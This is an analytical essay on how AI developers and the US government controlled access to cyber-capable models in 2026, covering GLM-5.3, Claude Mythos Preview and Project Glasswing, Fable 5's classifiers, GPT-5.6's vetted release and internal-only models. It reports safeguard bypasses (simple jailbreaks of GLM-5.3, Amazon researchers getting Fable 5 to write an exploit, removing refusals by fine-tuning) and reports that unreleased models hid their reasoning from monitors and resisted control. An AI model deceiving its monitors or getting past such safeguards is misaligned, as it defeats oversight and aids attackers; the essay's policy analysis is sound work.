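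According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about level with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0%. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

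In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from it.

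The comparison of safeguards suggests Z.ai may have been careless, but better safeguards would not have changed much. AISI points out that people who have the weights can train a model's refusals away, often easily. The more important finding is that an open-weight model had reached this level about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free competitors, so it has a commercial interest in warning people about GLM-5.3, just as OpenAI had an interest in making GPT-2 sound impressive. A column in the state-owned China Daily, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), had made this charge in July, before Anthropic's report. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants American companies to publish more open models, but he also has a commercial interest, because people need chips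 to run them. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that a few developers of closed models should not control the tools of cyber-defence.

Anthropic has an interest in the matter, so other evidence is useful. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published twelve days before theirs, that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These tests support Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities, but they do not measure how much damage attackers have done with it or how much defenders have gained.

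Z.ai's argument about cyber-defence is stronger than the complaint about motives. A hospital that Anthropic has not chosen as a partner can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own systems. But the hospital then has to repair them, and an attacker needs only one flaw that it missed. A developer that hosts its model can favour defenders by choosing who gets access, whereas under open release the outcome depends on which side is quicker.

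The supply of such models also depends on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts in July thought China might soon tighten its rules on open weights. If it did, the gap could widen again even if American companies changed nothing.

### Copying through the interface

Hosting may help competitors to catch up, because they can distil the model. Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence, but a quota limits each account, and a determined copier can open many. The copy also lacks the original developer's monitoring and rules about users.

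American developers have repeatedly complained about distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Such claims are hard to prove from a model's behaviour, partly because the internet now contains a lot of text written by other models.

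Distillation is also unlikely to fully explain how well Chinese models perform. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten simulated break-ins based on real vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. On these, GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai allegedly distilled it from. If the allegation is true, Z.ai must have added something of its own, and stricter quotas would slow such a company but not stop it.

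### Safeguards inside a downloaded model

If capable models will be downloadable anyway, controls that still work after download would help. Shevlane discussed this possibility briefly, called it an "uphill struggle", and listed three techniques from the research of the time.

One way to limit how people can use or modify a published model is to distil it into a smaller, simpler one before release. This hides the original structure, and the smaller model is harder to fine-tune. Another method, called MimosaNet, adds extra weights that have no effect unless someone changes them, which ruins the model's performance. A third is to train the model to work well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware and give to chosen users, though this doesn't control what those users do with the model. The first two methods obstruct useful changes as much as harmful ones,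 so they remove one of the main reasons for wanting the weights.

Researchers have since made more progress by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Shevlane had worried that someone with the weights could put such knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how hard it would be to restore knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Several of them worked at AISI or at EleutherAI, the group that had tried to replicate GPT-3.

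The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the data. To filter it, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. To simulate an attack, they fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

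The team reported that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model can write good software without knowing much about biological viruses, but finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Thinking Machines Lab accordingly refers only to capabilities that "depend on specialized knowledge", and calls their removal an open research question. A developer can at least decline to train a model specifically in hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

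In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data. Its researchers also fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its API, and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. This was a more realistic test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, because attackers can also fine-tune the model.

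Thinking Machines Lab did something similar before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its staff tested them for a wide range of harms and fine-tuned them to find the worst they could do. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its work. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

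For more capable models, Thinking Machines Lab proposes a new kind of staged release. Each stage would widen access to the same model, whereas the stages of GPT-2's release were larger and larger models. The stages would begin with a monitored API, access for vetted defenders or fine-tuning on the company's servers, and end with release of the weights if the evidence supports it. This avoids the main fault of the GPT-2 release, because a developer can still withdraw the model at every stage except the last. It also treats structured access as temporary, which partly answers the objection about power. But the company would still decide when the evidence was good enough, and it has an interest in open models because it sells a service for fine-tuning them.

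The test it applied to Inkling has another weakness. It compares a new model with the open-weight models that already exist, so the standard falls whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous one. OpenAI's reasoning about the last GPT-2 model, which was only slightly more convincing than the one before, had the same weakness. GLM-5.3 came out after Inkling, so a company that applied the same test in September could have published a model much better at hacking than Inkling and still concluded, correctly, that it was adding little to the risk.

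## Restricted releases in 2026 and access for outside researchers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities GLM-5.3 approached later that year, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic was worried about misuse, as OpenAI had been with GPT-2. OpenAI had released smaller versions of GPT-2 to everyone, but Anthropic kept the weights of its model and let a few organisations use the full version through an API.

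### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill with code. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It found another in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had repaired all of these before Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the details that lets it prove later that it knew them.

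Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

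The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", but Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

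The networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's, but the institute, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the model.

Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and organisations lobbied it for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It said its partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). These findings show that the model was useful, although the flaws remain dangerous until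 someone repairs them.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps the two apart with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange. If they detect a potentially harmful request about cybersecurity, they block Fable 5 from answering, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

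Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a minor way around them will usually get answers only to these harmless requests. The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could offer some people abilities that it refused to others.

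The arrangement lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, and his log shows a reply at 6:57 pm and the model unavailable at 6:59 (Willison, 2026).

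Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic has since widened access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company tried to relax some safeguards after customers complained about refusals. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts applications from people on ordinary paid plans. Anthropic still keeps Fable and Mythos separate. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a generally available model that passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models, while approved security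 teams can use Mythos 5.2.

### How the release differed from GPT-2's

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI worried about what people might write with GPT-2 and never found strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. The Decoder also describes an internal test on about a thousand open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview took control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 took control of one. These results measure what the model can do but are weak evidence of how much damage attackers would have done with it.

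The two companies also chose recipients for different purposes. OpenAI gave the unreleased GPT-2 to four research partners so they could study the model and its risks. The Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview so they could repair software, and anything they learned about the model was a by-product.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, though nearly all the customers who lost access had done nothing wrong. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the versions of GPT-2 it had published.

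Rivals caught up at least as quickly as in 2019, when Shevlane thinks the staged release gained four to seven months. On 26 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.6 Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that the model did not produce a complete working exploit for the Chromium or Firefox browsers without help. High training costs evidently did not hold back a company with resources like Anthropic's. OpenAI also kept its model's weights private, so developers still controlled access to these abilities, and the publication of GLM-5.3 did much more to end that control.

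Some people suspected other motives for the restriction. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasts the companies' warnings with their preparations to sell shares. The publicity was valuable to Anthropic, but the British tests show that the model's abilities were real. Willison (2026) accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

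Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. Its price, four to five times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with this. A shortage could explain why Anthropic admitted few customers in April, but not why it chose organisations that maintain critical software. It also can't explain the later split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they are the same underlying model and presumably cost about the same to run.

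### The US government and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a wider launch for GPT-5.6, but in late June the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

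The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would receive access and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving it "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed to this arrangement but said publicly that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

The government did not cite a legal power to insist. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had given agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory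 licensing or preclearance. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without statutory authority.

The framework was still unfinished when the White House made its request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

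CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official said the timing was entirely up to the companies.

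The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models it covered was unclear.

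For GPT-5.6, officials approved individual customers under criteria that outsiders could not read. This was not much like the model Shevlane had proposed for public access standards, alcohol laws, in which legislators publish an age limit and shopkeepers apply it to everyone. Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous administration, called the approval process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

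Shevlane was right that hosting makes a model easier to regulate, since the government had to deal with only one company. But dealing with one company also lets a government control access without passing a law or explaining its decisions. Shevlane had thought governments might require a minimum level of access for independent researchers, but the executive order sets none.

### Models that stay inside the company

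All these controls apply to outsiders. A developer that withholds a model can still use it, and its own staff and software may face fewer restrictions than any customer. Anthropic has described an unreleased "Model 2" that it uses heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

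Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that governance of internal use "appears absent". In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October 2026 analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh argued that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

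In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future ones for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies.

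Keeping such a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it but does not help if the model itself causes harm. The sources said the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills also attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, which had held back its own version of GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the general point, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models.

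In Shevlane's framework, the developer controls everyone else's access. A company could apply similar controls to itself by monitoring its own staff's use or limiting which systems a model can reach. But nobody outside the company can take a model away from the developer the way the developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Internal-only use also concentrates power further, because outsiders would lose even supervised access to the strongest models.

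### Access for people who study the models

Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company controls its models well if they cannot examine them. In 2019, the Grover team decided that it could not do its research with OpenAI's limited version of GPT-2. Shevlane recognised that hosting could create the same problem and suggested several remedies. Developers could give researchers deeper access than ordinary customers have. They could offer checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, so that researchers could see how an ability develops. Researchers could also send an analysis to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results without sharing the weights.

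Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager developed these ideas in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They examined what access different kinds of research need and recommended that developers build special APIs for research. For instance, measuring political bias may require only the model's answers, but studying how the model produces them requires access to its internal calculations.

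Stephen Casper and colleagues applied a similar argument to safety audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and may never think of the input that causes a dangerous failure. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations, which let auditors search for such inputs more systematically and fine-tune the model to check for abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. They argued that developers could provide all this without undue risk of leaks, for instance by letting auditors work on company servers.

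Their case has since become stronger. Mills reports that some advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. An auditor who sees only such a model's output is unlikely to notice this.

The access that developers offered in 2025 and 2026 mostly fell short of these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some researchers free API credits, which make ordinary access cheaper but don't let researchers examine the models more closely. OpenAI had outside specialists try to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, and Anthropic invited security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's. Anthropic's verification programmes also give approved biologists and security professionals a model that refuses fewer requests, which helps them in their own work but teaches them little more about how the model works.

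Government bodies receive more access and support. Anthropic promised them early access to its most capable models and the safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. This is useful, but independent academics can't apply for it, and the developer still chooses much of what evaluators see.

The Amazon report shows both the value and the limits of testing a model from outside. The researchers needed only prompts to find a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. But the finding did not show how much an attacker would gain, and the government restricted the models before Anthropic had compared them with weaker models. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for such gaps. The scale would account for how much new ability a gap gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it.

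### How much the chapter influenced

Shevlane influenced later research. Bucknall and Trager built directly on his proposals and used his term, "structured access," in their title, and Seger and colleagues recommended it as an alternative to open release.

His influence on companies is much harder to establish. OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API about a year and a half before he posted the chapter, so he named and analysed something that already existed. Project Glasswing closely resembles what he described, with a hosted model, approved users and limits on what those users may do. But Anthropic's announcement does not mention the chapter or use the term "structured access", and OpenAI called its own version "differentiated access". Both companies also make money by hosting models, so they would probably have developed similar controls without him. People at either company may have read the chapter,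 but nothing in their public explanations suggests that it changed a decision.

Companies already had reason to host their models, so the proposals that went against their interests are a better test of Shevlane's influence. He wanted deeper access for researchers, public standards and a central service to decide on access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, but in October security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions still had to apply to Anthropic.
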